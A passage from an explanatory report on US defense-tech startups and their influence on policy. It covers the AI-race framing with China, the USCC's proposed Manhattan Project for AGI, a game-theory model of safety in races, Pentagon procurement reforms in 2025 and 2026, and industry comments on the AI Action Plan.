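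Someone who wants to remove a particular rule has to show how much delay it causes and what it prevents. Suppose a military skips a three-month test of a drone's target recognition. It gets the drones three months earlier, but a fault the test would have revealed then grounds the whole fleet for a year. If a three-month approval process had never found a problem, though, dropping it would be an easy decision. The race with China makes the three months saved more valuable in both cases, but it also makes a year without the drones more harmful.

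The argument becomes much harder to limit when its supporters treat defeat as an infinite loss. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks told a White House AI event in July 2025 that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable". Sacks was then President Trump's AI adviser, and his venture firm had invested in Anduril. Taken literally, his statement implies that any rule that even slightly reduced the chance of winning would be unjustified, whatever it prevented. Few people would accept that conclusion about nuclear weapons, although the stakes were at least as high, and the United States kept many nuclear safety rules throughout the Cold War.

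### Jacob Helberg and the "Manhattan Project" for AI

Helberg is the best-known case of someone who worked for a defense startup while helping to advise Congress on AI. The Revolving Door Project reports that he advised Karp from 2023 to 2025 and sat on the commission in 2023 and 2024, appointed by Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican speaker of the House. His 2025 disclosure lists Palantir stock worth between $100,001 and $250,000. His Palantir job was public, since his official USCC biography, *Jacob Helberg*, opens with it.

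On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* lists the program first among its ten key recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

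Helberg became the public face of the proposal. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters (Martina and Tong, 2024), which identified him as an adviser to Palantir's chief executive. But the proposal appears to have come from another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide, who told Axios (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table" with the other members. The Washington Times (2024) reported his argument that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got to AGI first.

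The report offered little evidence for its central point. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, written the day the report was published, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that AGI came up only a few times in 793 pages, always in the recommendations. He found nothing to support Helberg's statement. The commission had good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, including the 2017 plan. But Lovely pointed out that the plan's target for 2030 was an AI industry worth one trillion yuan, which suggests ordinary industrial growth more than a pursuit of AGI.

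The commission's staff drew a similar distinction sixteen months after the report. Luong explained that the Chinese term often translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI, not necessarily AI that equals human intelligence. She wrote that the aim in Chinese policy is to raise productivity in particular industries.

Kuiken replied that the absence of evidence proves little. In May 2025 he said Americans should assume that China's "best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025). This caution has a precedent, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. Lovely cites an example of the opposite mistake, when American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

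Congress did not create the program in the year after the report. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the government's laboratories and data to speed up scientific research with AI. In his order, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission isn't a crash program to build AGI. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital but preferred something like the Apollo program, which they described as an effort by the whole society. Craig Martell had earlier run the Pentagon's AI office.

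The evidence that Helberg influenced the recommendation is weak, although he clearly had access and it matched Palantir's general view that the government should pay companies to keep America ahead in AI. Kuiken claimed credit for the idea, and he could have found it in many places. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, an essay that circulated widely in June 2024. Karp had compared AI weapons to the atomic bomb in The New York Times in 2023, but that isn't a call for an AGI program, and the "Manhattan Project" he calls for in his book concerns battlefield AI. Palantir also would not have been an obvious beneficiary, since it builds on other companies' models and cloud services.

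The case that Helberg influenced Trump's repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety is somewhat stronger. Helberg and his associates drafted an order to undo it in 2024, and Trump revoked it on returning to office. The Revolving Door Project concludes that Helberg "got exactly what he wanted". This time his request came before the decision, and he had met Trump in person. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, so it would probably have happened without his draft. Helberg became an under secretary of state in 2025 and launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want to build AI supply chains together.

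### Different conclusions from the same race

Six weeks after his advertisement, Wang argued against an American Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The paper argues that China would see a crash program to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, as a threat to its survival. According to the paper, China might steal the technology or sabotage the data centers before the United States could finish. A project on that scale would also be hard to hide.

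"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence instead. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power would hold back from trying to dominate through AI because it would know that a rival could cripple the attempt. The paper combines this with tighter control of AI chips, to keep them from terrorists and hostile states, and more American production of chips and drones. This is still a strategy for competing with China, and it is compatible with Wang's view that the military should adopt AI quickly. Critics doubt that sabotage would work reliably or that governments would recognize when to use it, which weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

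The industry is also split over whether to sell advanced AI chips to China. Wang and his coauthors want the government to track where the chips go. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for strict controls in January 2025, saying that China's access to chips would decide whether it could match American AI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants to sell to China because he thinks bans push Chinese developers toward Huawei and make the United States lose its position as the world's standard. Sacks made much the same case inside the White House, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

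All of them say they want America to win, so the race framing can't settle whether to sell the chips to China. Their commercial interests predict their positions better. Nvidia would earn billions from the sales, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Both sides can also cite evidence. The USCC found that export controls had undercut China's access to the best chips but had also spurred its own chip industry to develop faster. Luong adds that the controls do little to stop China from gaining an advantage from its factory data.

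### A model of two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to show why competitors might sacrifice safety. In the model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and everyone gets zero. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing.

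Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to overtake it, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to the follower. Staying behind is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get by staying behind. The leader therefore can't go above 0.6 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and at 0.6 the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

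In general, the safest level the leader can afford is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster changes quickly with both:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the model, a disaster is more likely when the leader's lead is small and enmity is high, which are the conditions people describe when they warn that China is close and call defeat unthinkable. The model therefore gives some support to policies that widen the American lead, such as chip controls, provided that the leader spends the extra time on safety. It does not support welcoming weaker rules because a rival is close, since the leader ends up worse off too. Armstrong and his coauthors also found that more teams and better information about one another's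 progress can each increase the danger.

The model fits AGI much better than it fits what defense startups mostly sell. It assumes that one team wins everything and that safety work always slows a team down. But an army can buy drones from several companies, and testing may help it win a war because a drone that misidentifies targets is a bad weapon. A faulty drone can still kill civilians or friendly troops before anyone corrects the fault, and a supplier that is paid on delivery has less reason to look for faults than the soldiers do.

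### Whether talk of a race is itself dangerous

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race carries risks even if nobody is racing. It can encourage developers to cut corners on safety, make open debate look like disloyalty, and discourage the cooperation countries need to manage shared dangers. It can also start a real race, because each government speeds up when it hears the other talk of winning. They suggested that governments present AI as a way to solve common problems.

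Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then, people were increasingly talking about a race to AGI or superintelligence, and he found little evidence that China's government was in such a race. He worried that American leaders would accept serious risks to beat an opponent that had different goals. The writer Gwern Branwen, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or so. Branwen argued that if it neither attacked China's AI projects nor reached an agreement, China would catch up, now convinced that it had to.

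Defenders of the race framing can reasonably answer doubts about China's intentions by pointing out that Chinese companies don't need orders from Beijing to pursue AGI. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said it is their goal, and a government that now cares mainly about factories could later take over their work. This is a weaker reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that the framing causes harm whether or not it is accurate. Randall Schriver, the USCC's vice chair, showed the attitude that worries them when Axios asked him whether a race to AGI called for stronger regulation. He said he wasn't concerned at that point and would worry more if the United States were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

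Better evidence could settle some of the disagreement. A Chinese crash program to build AGI would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which satellites and trade records can partly reveal. For military AI, it would help to know how many systems each side has fielded and how well they work. The startups' manifestos contain very little of this evidence, and much of the evidence about American systems would have to come from the tests that some people want to shorten.

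## How purchasing rules changed, and how much the companies caused

Between March and December 2025, the Trump administration and Congress rewrote many of the rules for buying military technology. Defense startups and their investors had asked for most of the changes, in some cases for years. Purchasing is the best place to look for a company's effect on policy because both the requests and the rules are documented.

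### What they asked for

Other transaction agreements come up most often. Eric Schmidt praised them before the House Armed Services Committee in 2018 and recommended them again in 2019 as chair of the Defense Innovation Board, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Shyam Sankar of Palantir told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with them. Palantir also wanted the Pentagon to obey the 1990s law that favors commercial products, and sued the Army over that law in 2016.

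Another complaint is about cost disclosures. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a contractor that faces too little competition must certify that its cost and pricing data are accurate, and the government can recover money if they aren't. Separate accounting standards govern how contractors record their costs. *Defense Acquisition Reform*, an article by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that accounting and administrative costs can exceed a startup's whole operating budget.

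Startups also disliked the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, in which military staff wrote and approved detailed requirements before the Pentagon could buy a product. A company whose finished product met no approved requirement had to wait until staff wrote and approved one. Finally, startups wanted officials to be able to move money between projects without waiting for the next budget.

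Some requests were tailored to investors. In a Hoover Institution paper, *The Warfighter's Pipeline*, Berkenstock and Chung (2025) asked Congress to fit defense contracts to the schedule of venture funding, in which each round pays for 18 to 24 months of work. Their model was an Air Force program that typically requires Pentagon program offices to match a research award of $3 million to $15 million and private investors to contribute twice the award. They wanted a Pentagon-wide version, with the private money due only after the award.

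The table sets the main requests beside what the government did.

| Request | Examples | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use of other transaction agreements | Schmidt, 2018 and 2019; Sankar, 2023 | Default for software, March 2025; preferred for defense purchases in general, April 2025 |
| Preference for commercial products | Palantir's lawsuit, 2016 | Two executive orders, April 2025; provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act |
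| Fewer cost disclosures | Andreessen Horowitz, by its own later account | Higher thresholds in the fiscal 2026 act |
| End to the central requirements process | Sankar's 2024 essay, in general terms | Hegseth abolished it in 2025 |
| Flexible budgets | Stephens, 2022; Sankar, 2024 | Officials now manage groups of related programs, but Congress still sets the budget lines |

### From request to rule

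On March 6, 2025, Hegseth told Pentagon offices to use other transaction agreements by default for software, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). His order paired them with commercial solutions openings.

In April President Trump signed an order that extended the preference for these agreements to defense purchases in general. *Defense Procurement Reform for Startups Building for National Security* (2025), a note by the law firm Fenwick for startups and their investors, said the order also gave first preference to commercial products. Major programs that were too late or too expensive could be canceled. A second order that month made every agency review purchases already under way that should have been commercial.

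Hegseth then abolished the central requirements process, which the Pentagon had created in 2003 under Donald Rumsfeld. On November 7 he presented an Acquisition Transformation Strategy, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In the strategy, the Pentagon blamed the Truth in Negotiations Act for slowing contracts and promised to apply it less, Toh and Ayoub report.

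Congress had started working on changes to purchasing rules before Hegseth took office. Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, introduced the FoRGED bill in December 2024. Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, followed with the SPEED bill in June 2025. By mid-July both armed services committees had approved drafts of the annual defense act, and the House version contained sweeping purchasing reforms, as Shane (2025) reported in *House panel advances DOD policy bill with sweeping acquisition reforms*.

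The final act, which became law in December, contains large parts of both bills. It organizes purchasing by portfolio, so that one official oversees a group of related programs and can shift money and schedules among them more easily. It raises the accounting thresholds and creates a program called BOOST to support startups. It also changes what counts as "past performance", the record a company must show before officials trust it with important work. Previously only government defense contracts counted, which put companies that had never held one at a disadvantage. Commercial use and testing now count too.

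a16z says many of these provisions reflect ideas it had long advocated, but it also lists two defeats. Section 824 of the Senate bill would have required the Pentagon to buy commercial items through commercial procedures unless it needed a system made specifically for defense. Congress dropped it. Congress also declined to widen the legal category of "nontraditional defense contractor" as far as the firm wanted.

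Nontraditional contractors are exempt from many accounting and audit rules. A company generally loses nontraditional status if it has performed a contract subject to the full Cost Accounting Standards within the past year, so a single large contract can bring a startup a lot of new paperwork. a16z wants the status to depend instead on how much a company relies on the government to reimburse its research and bidding costs. That would solve a real problem for small companies, but it could also let a company with billions of dollars in military sales keep the exemptions indefinitely, as long as it paid for its own research.

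Some of the fiscal 2026 provisions will take effect only when agencies write new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer, according to *FY 2026 NDAA*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Existing law also limits what the administration can do by order, and only Congress can change it. Trump and Hegseth want officials to use other transaction agreements far more widely, but *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, points out that the law still ties these agreements to research and prototype projects.

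Congress had still not finished the fiscal 2027 defense act in early December 2026. The House had passed its $1.15 trillion version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Nearly all Democrats, including Smith, who had co-sponsored the purchasing reforms a year earlier, opposed it because of the war with Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version for the same reason. a16z had asked for this act to revive both of its defeated proposals. The Senate committee added at least two measures that few contractors would have requested: limits on stock buybacks and a "right to repair", which would make it easier for the military to maintain its own equipment (Defense Daily).

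### The 2016 production path

The most valuable purchasing rule for startups is probably the provision in the fiscal 2016 act that lets the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without a second competition. Others clearly led the effort to create it, not the startups.

President Obama signed the act in November 2015, more than two years before the first request listed above for wider use of these agreements. No public record shows that Palantir asked for the provision, though it could have lobbied privately. Even inside the Pentagon, few people seem to have noticed the change. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits Lauren Dailey, an Army purchasing officer posted to the Defense Innovation Unit, with spotting it in an act of more than 500 pages. The unit then combined the agreements with commercial solutions openings and awarded 104 contracts worth $354 million within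 about three years.

John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee when the act passed, also helped to organize the industry. The Silicon Valley Defense Group writes that it began in 2015 with a mandate from him. Christian Brose, the committee's staff director under McCain, went to work for Anduril in 2018.

Most of the growth in these agreements also came before the companies' later requests. GAO found that the Pentagon's spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to nearly $17 billion in 2021, and to more than $18 billion in 2024. Even without the $3.4 billion for a Covid vaccine included in the 2021 total, the increase over those five years was about sevenfold. The Pentagon was already using the agreements on a large scale when Sankar praised them in 2023 and asked for more.

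The companies' influence on Hegseth's software directive is harder to judge. Schmidt, Sankar and others had asked for something like it years earlier, but the two purchasing tools it made the default were the Defense Innovation Unit's own method. The wording therefore suggests the unit's influence at least as much as any company's.

### The commercial preference

Palantir more plausibly affected the commercial preference. In its 2016 lawsuit, Palantir complained that officials ignored the existing law without consequences. Nine years after the company won, Trump's second April order made agencies look for purchases that should have been commercial. Hart (2026), Sankar's colleague and coauthor, writes in *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* that section 1822 of the fiscal 2026 act essentially requires the defense secretary to approve every noncommercial purchase.

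Palantir asked first, at least among the startups, and the government adopted a remedy for its particular complaint. That is better evidence of the company's influence than a shared wish for speed. Palantir also had access, since one of its former executives was federal chief information officer in 2025 and Sankar had testified in Congress. But no public document shows that anyone from Palantir proposed the review or drafted section 1822.

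Congress wrote the preference for commercial products into law decades ago, before Palantir existed. Large software companies also benefit from it, and William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wants to go further and treat every nontraditional contractor as a commercial company. But Palantir may well have helped turn the preference from a principle into a procedure that purchasing officers have to follow.

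That procedure has changed few purchases so far. Hart cites government records showing that 61 percent of the purchases reviewed under the order were noncommercial. Some of those purchases, such as submarine parts, have no commercial equivalent, but the records also show that officials denied less than 1 percent of the requests to proceed with noncommercial purchases.

Hart and a16z disagree about how much the companies won on this point. Hart calls the new measures strong, while a16z complains that Congress left the commercial preference dependent on whoever runs the Pentagon. They may both be right, because every noncommercial purchase now needs the secretary's approval, but nothing stops the secretary from approving them all.

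### Older and wider pressures

Rumsfeld complained about the Pentagon's purchasing rules on September 10, 2001, but the terrorist attacks the next day turned the department's attention to other problems. His speech can't explain why the government acted in 2025. Ash Carter's creation of the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015 explains more, since Hegseth later made the unit's methods the default for software.

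The reforms also had support from both parties, so they didn't depend on the companies' allies in the Trump administration. The SPEED bill had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. At a 2026 event, Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, said attitudes had shifted among members of both parties who set defense policy and budgets, partly because the war in Ukraine had made the military's needs clearer, according to the Reagan Foundation (2026). The war showed how quickly an army can use up drones and missiles, which is a good argument for faster buying and larger factories but has little to do with how much cost data a contractor should disclose.

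Given these pressures, Congress would probably have passed some kind of purchasing reform in 2025 without the startups. The case that the companies influenced the law is strongest for particular clauses, such as the one on past performance, which solves a problem that mainly affects commercial companies new to defense. Even for those clauses, a16z's claim to have long advocated the changes comes from an article published after the act passed.

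The investors may also have influenced Congress just by investing. Berkenstock and Chung quote Wicker's warning, written before he introduced his bill, that "private capital will dry up sooner or later" if the Pentagon didn't start moving new companies into production. Once venture firms had put billions of dollars into defense companies, a senator who cared about the supply of weapons had a reason to worry about the investors' returns, even without being lobbied.

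### Who received the money

The startups' revenue is growing quickly from a very small base. The Pentagon spent nearly $2 billion in 2024 on 99 leading startups, not counting SpaceX, up from $856 million in 2023, according to Defense Daily. Contract money for the 15 most highly valued startups tripled between fiscal 2022 and 2025, according to *Headlines*, a roundup in the newsletter Defense Tech and Acquisition. They still received less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract money.

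Toh and Ayoub write that most of the money from other transaction agreements has gone to the primes. GAO's data on this are inconclusive. The Pentagon committed $62.9 billion through prototype and production agreements between fiscal 2021 and 2024. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon received $6.9 billion of it directly, or 11 percent. Boeing and General Dynamics were not among the ten largest recipients, so their direct awards could total at most about $2 billion.

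The uncertainty comes from consortia, groups of hundreds of companies and universities that compete for projects through a manager. About $29 billion went through them, and the Pentagon often records the manager as the recipient. Unless many of the primes' subsidiaries appear under other names, the primes would need to have received more than three quarters of the consortium money to end up with more than half of all the money. They could have received that much, because a few large projects can account for most of the dollars. However, GAO found that in four consortia, nontraditional contractors led 50 to 60 percent of the projects awarded in fiscal 2021 to 2023.

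Large, established companies can count as "nontraditional." Microsoft, which received $1.7 billion, and the drug company AstraZeneca, which received $1.5 billion, both do. A prime contractor can also win an agreement by giving a nontraditional partner a significant part of the work. About 94 percent of the money went to agreements with a significant nontraditional participant, but the Pentagon doesn't know how much those participants received.

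These agreements are also a rare way into the defense business. An analysis of suppliers by PW Communications (2026) found that they never accounted for more than 1.8 percent of new vendors' routes into it, and that 84 percent of new vendors were traditional contractors. The analysis counts companies, not dollars, so it would miss the effect of a few startups winning very large contracts.

Hart finds little change in the Pentagon's overall spending and concludes that reform has stalled. Commercial products made up 16 percent of spending in 2016 and about 19 percent in fiscal 2025, while the five primes consistently received about a third. But she estimates that only about $100 billion of the $490 billion the Pentagon committed in fiscal 2025 was for new purchases, and the rest continued older programs. Of the new spending, 38.5 percent was commercial, about twice the overall share. To raise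 the overall share by five percentage points in a single year, the Pentagon would have to make 63 percent of its new purchases commercial.

So total spending will look much the same for years even if the reforms work. Hart's data also end in September 2025, before the November strategy and the fiscal 2026 act. The data are fair evidence that the companies hadn't captured the defense budget by then, but they can't show whether the new rules will help the companies do so.

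The same problem affects the early evidence on Hegseth's directive. Spending on information technology through other transaction agreements stayed about level from fiscal 2023 to 2025, according to GovWin IQ's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), but the directive was in force for only about half of fiscal 2025.

The largest recent orders have gone to established companies. Another issue of *Headlines* describes a $77 billion contract for submarines and a $54 billion contract for Patriot missiles. Each is worth more than all the "other transaction" agreements of the previous two years combined. The quickest way to replace missiles used in a war is to order more of the ones that factories already make. A Senate spending bill for fiscal 2027 would provide $40.6 billion for long-term contracts to produce nine existing missiles, made mainly by Lockheed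 Martin and RTX, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. It would provide $1.9 billion for munitions from new entrants.

Faster buying has not always meant more competition. In fiscal 2025 the Army, Navy and Air Force spent $97 billion with companies that received at least 90 percent of their money without competing for it, up 57 percent from the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026). The report attributes the surge to the Pentagon's push for speed, although most of the new rules came late in that fiscal year or after it. Startups usually ask for both speed and competition, but buying from a supplier the Pentagon already knows is often faster than holding a competition.

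### Evidence that open competitions help

The best evidence for reform comes from small research contracts. In *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2021), the economists Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues studied a change in how the Air Force awards these contracts to small companies. Traditionally, the Air Force described a technology it wanted and companies competed to develop it. From 2018, it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

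Companies that win awards are usually better than those that lose, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit of winning. The economists therefore compared companies whose scores from Air Force evaluators fell just above and just below the cutoff for an award, since these should be much alike apart from the award. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital by roughly 5 percentage points and its chance of winning a Pentagon contract outside the program by roughly 7 points. Both increases were large relative to the usual rates. Winning a traditional competition had no measurable effect on either outcome, but it did make a company more likely to win further awards from the same program.

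The study supports one of the startups' requests quite directly. When the Pentagon lets companies suggest solutions instead of specifying them in advance, it attracts new suppliers, and some of them go on to sell it more, which is a reason to abolish the old requirements process. But the study covered early research, and it measured investment and contracts, not whether the products worked in combat. It provides no evidence for giving a large production contract to a single supplier or for asking that supplier for less information about its costs.

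### What auditors could not find out

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2021 and 2022 that the department didn't know how many other transaction agreements it had, what they were worth or which had led to production, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. GAO found some of the same gaps in September 2025. For fiscal 2023, the Pentagon had told Congress of 48 standard production contracts that grew out of prototype agreements. GAO found that only seven of the 48 were standard production contracts. Officials blamed a missing field in their data collection form.

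Without such records, nobody can say how often the agreements produce something that troops use. In fiscal 2024 the Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototypes and $2 billion to production under these agreements. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that few prototypes succeed, because the second figure excludes production under standard contracts and many prototypes take years to reach mass production. The auditors also recommended in 2022 that the Pentagon track how much money each consortium receives, and GAO lists that recommendation as only partly addressed.

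GAO's closer look at 18 weapon programs showed mixed results for prototype agreements. Space Force officials said that one agreement had cut two to three months from a selection process they expected to last five months. Yet ten of the 18 programs had switched to standard contracts for production, the more expensive stage, or planned to. Officials said standard contracts let them see a contractor's costs and lowered the risk of paying too much. Their preference weakens the case for making prototype agreements the default through production.

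A flexible agreement doesn't guarantee a good product. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets and had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025. After technical problems and delays, the Army planned to hold a new competition. GAO does not attribute these problems to the type of agreement, and Pentagon officials told GAO that even a well-written agreement can't make up for poor planning.

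### Less information about prices

The case for deregulation is weakest for cost disclosures. Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962, after contractors had overcharged the government, to require certified cost data on contracts above $100,000. The threshold is now $10 million, a hundred times as high, while consumer prices have risen about elevenfold. A high threshold also makes it easier to split an order into pieces that fall below it. Toh and Ayoub report that TransDigm, which sells aircraft parts, avoided providing certified data on 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profit.

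Commercial products are exempt whatever they cost, on the theory that competition for ordinary customers keeps prices down. In the 1990s Congress extended the exemption to military products "of a type" that the public buys, even if nobody outside the military buys that product. Honeywell doubled the price of the engine for the Chinook helicopter after the Pentagon classified it as commercial. Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors used the same exemption to inflate the prices of spare parts for the C-130J transport plane.

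None of these companies is a startup, and the cases don't show that startups overcharge. But the Pentagon has also applied the exemption to licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System and to Anduril's underwater drones. Both companies can point to commercial technology in their products, but the military versions have features that no ordinary customer needs, such as the ability to handle classified data or carry weapons. Civilian prices are therefore a poor guide to what they should cost. Nor can an official tell whether a price is fair just because the contract fixes it. This matters most when a product has become hard to replace, as Maven has.

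Critics of the disclosure rules say the paperwork delays contracts and discourages newcomers. Toh and Ayoub reply that the act mostly covers information a business collects anyway, and that contractors can bill the government for the cost of complying. That may understate the burden on a company with no accounting staff for government work. But federal law already exempts nontraditional contractors from providing certified data, so the higher threshold helps newcomers least, though reformers often defend it as a way to help them. a16z itself says the new accounting thresholds also make compliance easier for the primes.

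## American AI strategy since 2025

Purchasing rules cover only how the Pentagon buys AI. The Trump administration has addressed what the Pentagon wants AI for, and how much risk it will accept to get it, in a national AI plan (July 2025), a Pentagon strategy (January 2026) and a presidential memorandum (June 2026). Palantir, Scale AI and the venture firm a16z sent the White House written advice before the national plan came out, so readers can compare their requests with the policies that followed.

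### Comments on the AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, three days after his inauguration, Trump ordered his staff to prepare an AI Action Plan. The White House science office asked the public for ideas and received 10,068 eligible responses, according to NITRD, the federal office that helped collect them. Neither Anduril nor Shield AI appears to have publicized a comment of its own.

Palantir (2025) wrote mostly about how the government buys and uses software. It asked for wider use of other transaction agreements, with fixed prices and standard commercial terms for intellectual property. It wanted agencies to approve AI systems for government networks faster and to accept one another's approvals. It also asked for small government teams trained to test AI, and for "testbeds" where companies could try their products on agencies' real data with personal details removed. Its most ambitious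 request was that every agency aim to spend 1 percent of its budget on AI. For the Pentagon, whose budget is roughly $850 billion a year, that would be $8.5 billion, more than nine times Palantir's defense revenue for fiscal 2025.

Scale AI urged the government to use more AI itself and to give allies full access to American technology. It also wanted officials to review and enforce existing export controls before adding new ones. a16z said little about the military. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) argued that the federal government, not the states, should lead in regulating AI models, and that regulators should punish harmful uses instead of telling developers how to build models. It also asked for a new institute to give startups and researchers computing power, support for open models (which anyone can download and modify),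 and confirmation that copyright law allows developers to train models on protected works.

The table compares the main requests with the plan, which a policy archive reproduces as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Request | Who asked | What the plan adopted | Who else asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use of AI in government | Palantir, Scale AI | Yes, including at the Pentagon | Google, Center for Data Innovation |
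| Better ways to test AI | Palantir | Guidelines, testbeds and a Pentagon "virtual proving ground" | Center for Data Innovation, many others |
| American AI for allies | Scale AI | Yes, with an export program | Other AI developers |
| Better enforcement of chip export controls | Palantir, Scale AI | Yes | Anthropic, many others |
| Federal lead over the states | a16z | In part: less federal money for states with "burdensome" AI rules | OpenAI, Google |
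| Support for open models | a16z | Yes | Many others |
| Computing power for startups and researchers | a16z | Yes, but no new institute | Many others |
| Protection for training on copyrighted works | a16z | No | OpenAI, Google |
| 1 percent of agency budgets for AI | Palantir | No | Not known |
| A flagship AI project in every agency within nine months | Palantir | No | Not known |
| A global AI summit in Silicon Valley | Palantir | No | Not known |

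Trump's AI action plan calls for a Pentagon proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025). ExecutiveGov reported that the export measures include an order Trump signed on the day of the launch to promote complete packages of American AI abroad. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had asked for faster adoption, standard contract terms and free tools for testing AI. Maginative, a technology news site, noted that Google shared Palantir's interest in government adoption.

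In *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), posted two days after the plan's launch, Scale AI welcomed the plan and wrote that many parts of it "closely reflect" the company's recommendations. The claim is fair, and Scale also had unusual access because Michael Kratsios, one of its former executives, ran the office that asked for the comments. But Scale's requests were so general that almost any American AI company could have made the same claim.

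The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the comments. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 4,784 recommendations from 721 organizations, including 476 on how the government buys AI. Faster approval for government networks and standard commercial terms, both of which Palantir had requested, were among the main themes. The counts are approximate because AI did the sorting, but many other organizations clearly supported Palantir's requests.

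A company's less common requests are a better test of its influence, and most of Palantir's were not adopted. The plan omits the budget goal, nine-month deadline and summit that Palantir requested. a16z did not get the institute or copyright assurance it requested either.

One of Palantir's more specific requests succeeded, though not in the plan. The company proposed that the government review all planned and current projects for compliance with the law that favors commercial products, and consider reopening to competition any that broke it. A month later, Trump ordered agencies to review purchases under way that should have been commercial. Because Palantir had already proposed such a review publicly, the timing strengthens the case that it influenced the commercial preference, although nobody has shown that the order's drafters read its comments. The case is weaker for other transaction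 agreements, because Hegseth had made them the default for software nine days before Palantir commented, and its comments praised him for it.

A policy that matches a company's request also may not last. Palantir wanted strict controls to keep the best AI chips out of China, and the administration promised in its AI Action Plan to enforce its controls better. Five months later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

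Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the science office, as the main staff drafter. The Hill and Valley Forum and *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks cohosts, hosted the launch event. Both have ties to the industry, and their role is good evidence of access, but the plan was already finished by then. A year later, most of its 103 recommendations had seen some progress, although work on government purchasing was continuing, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

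### The "AI-first" strategy

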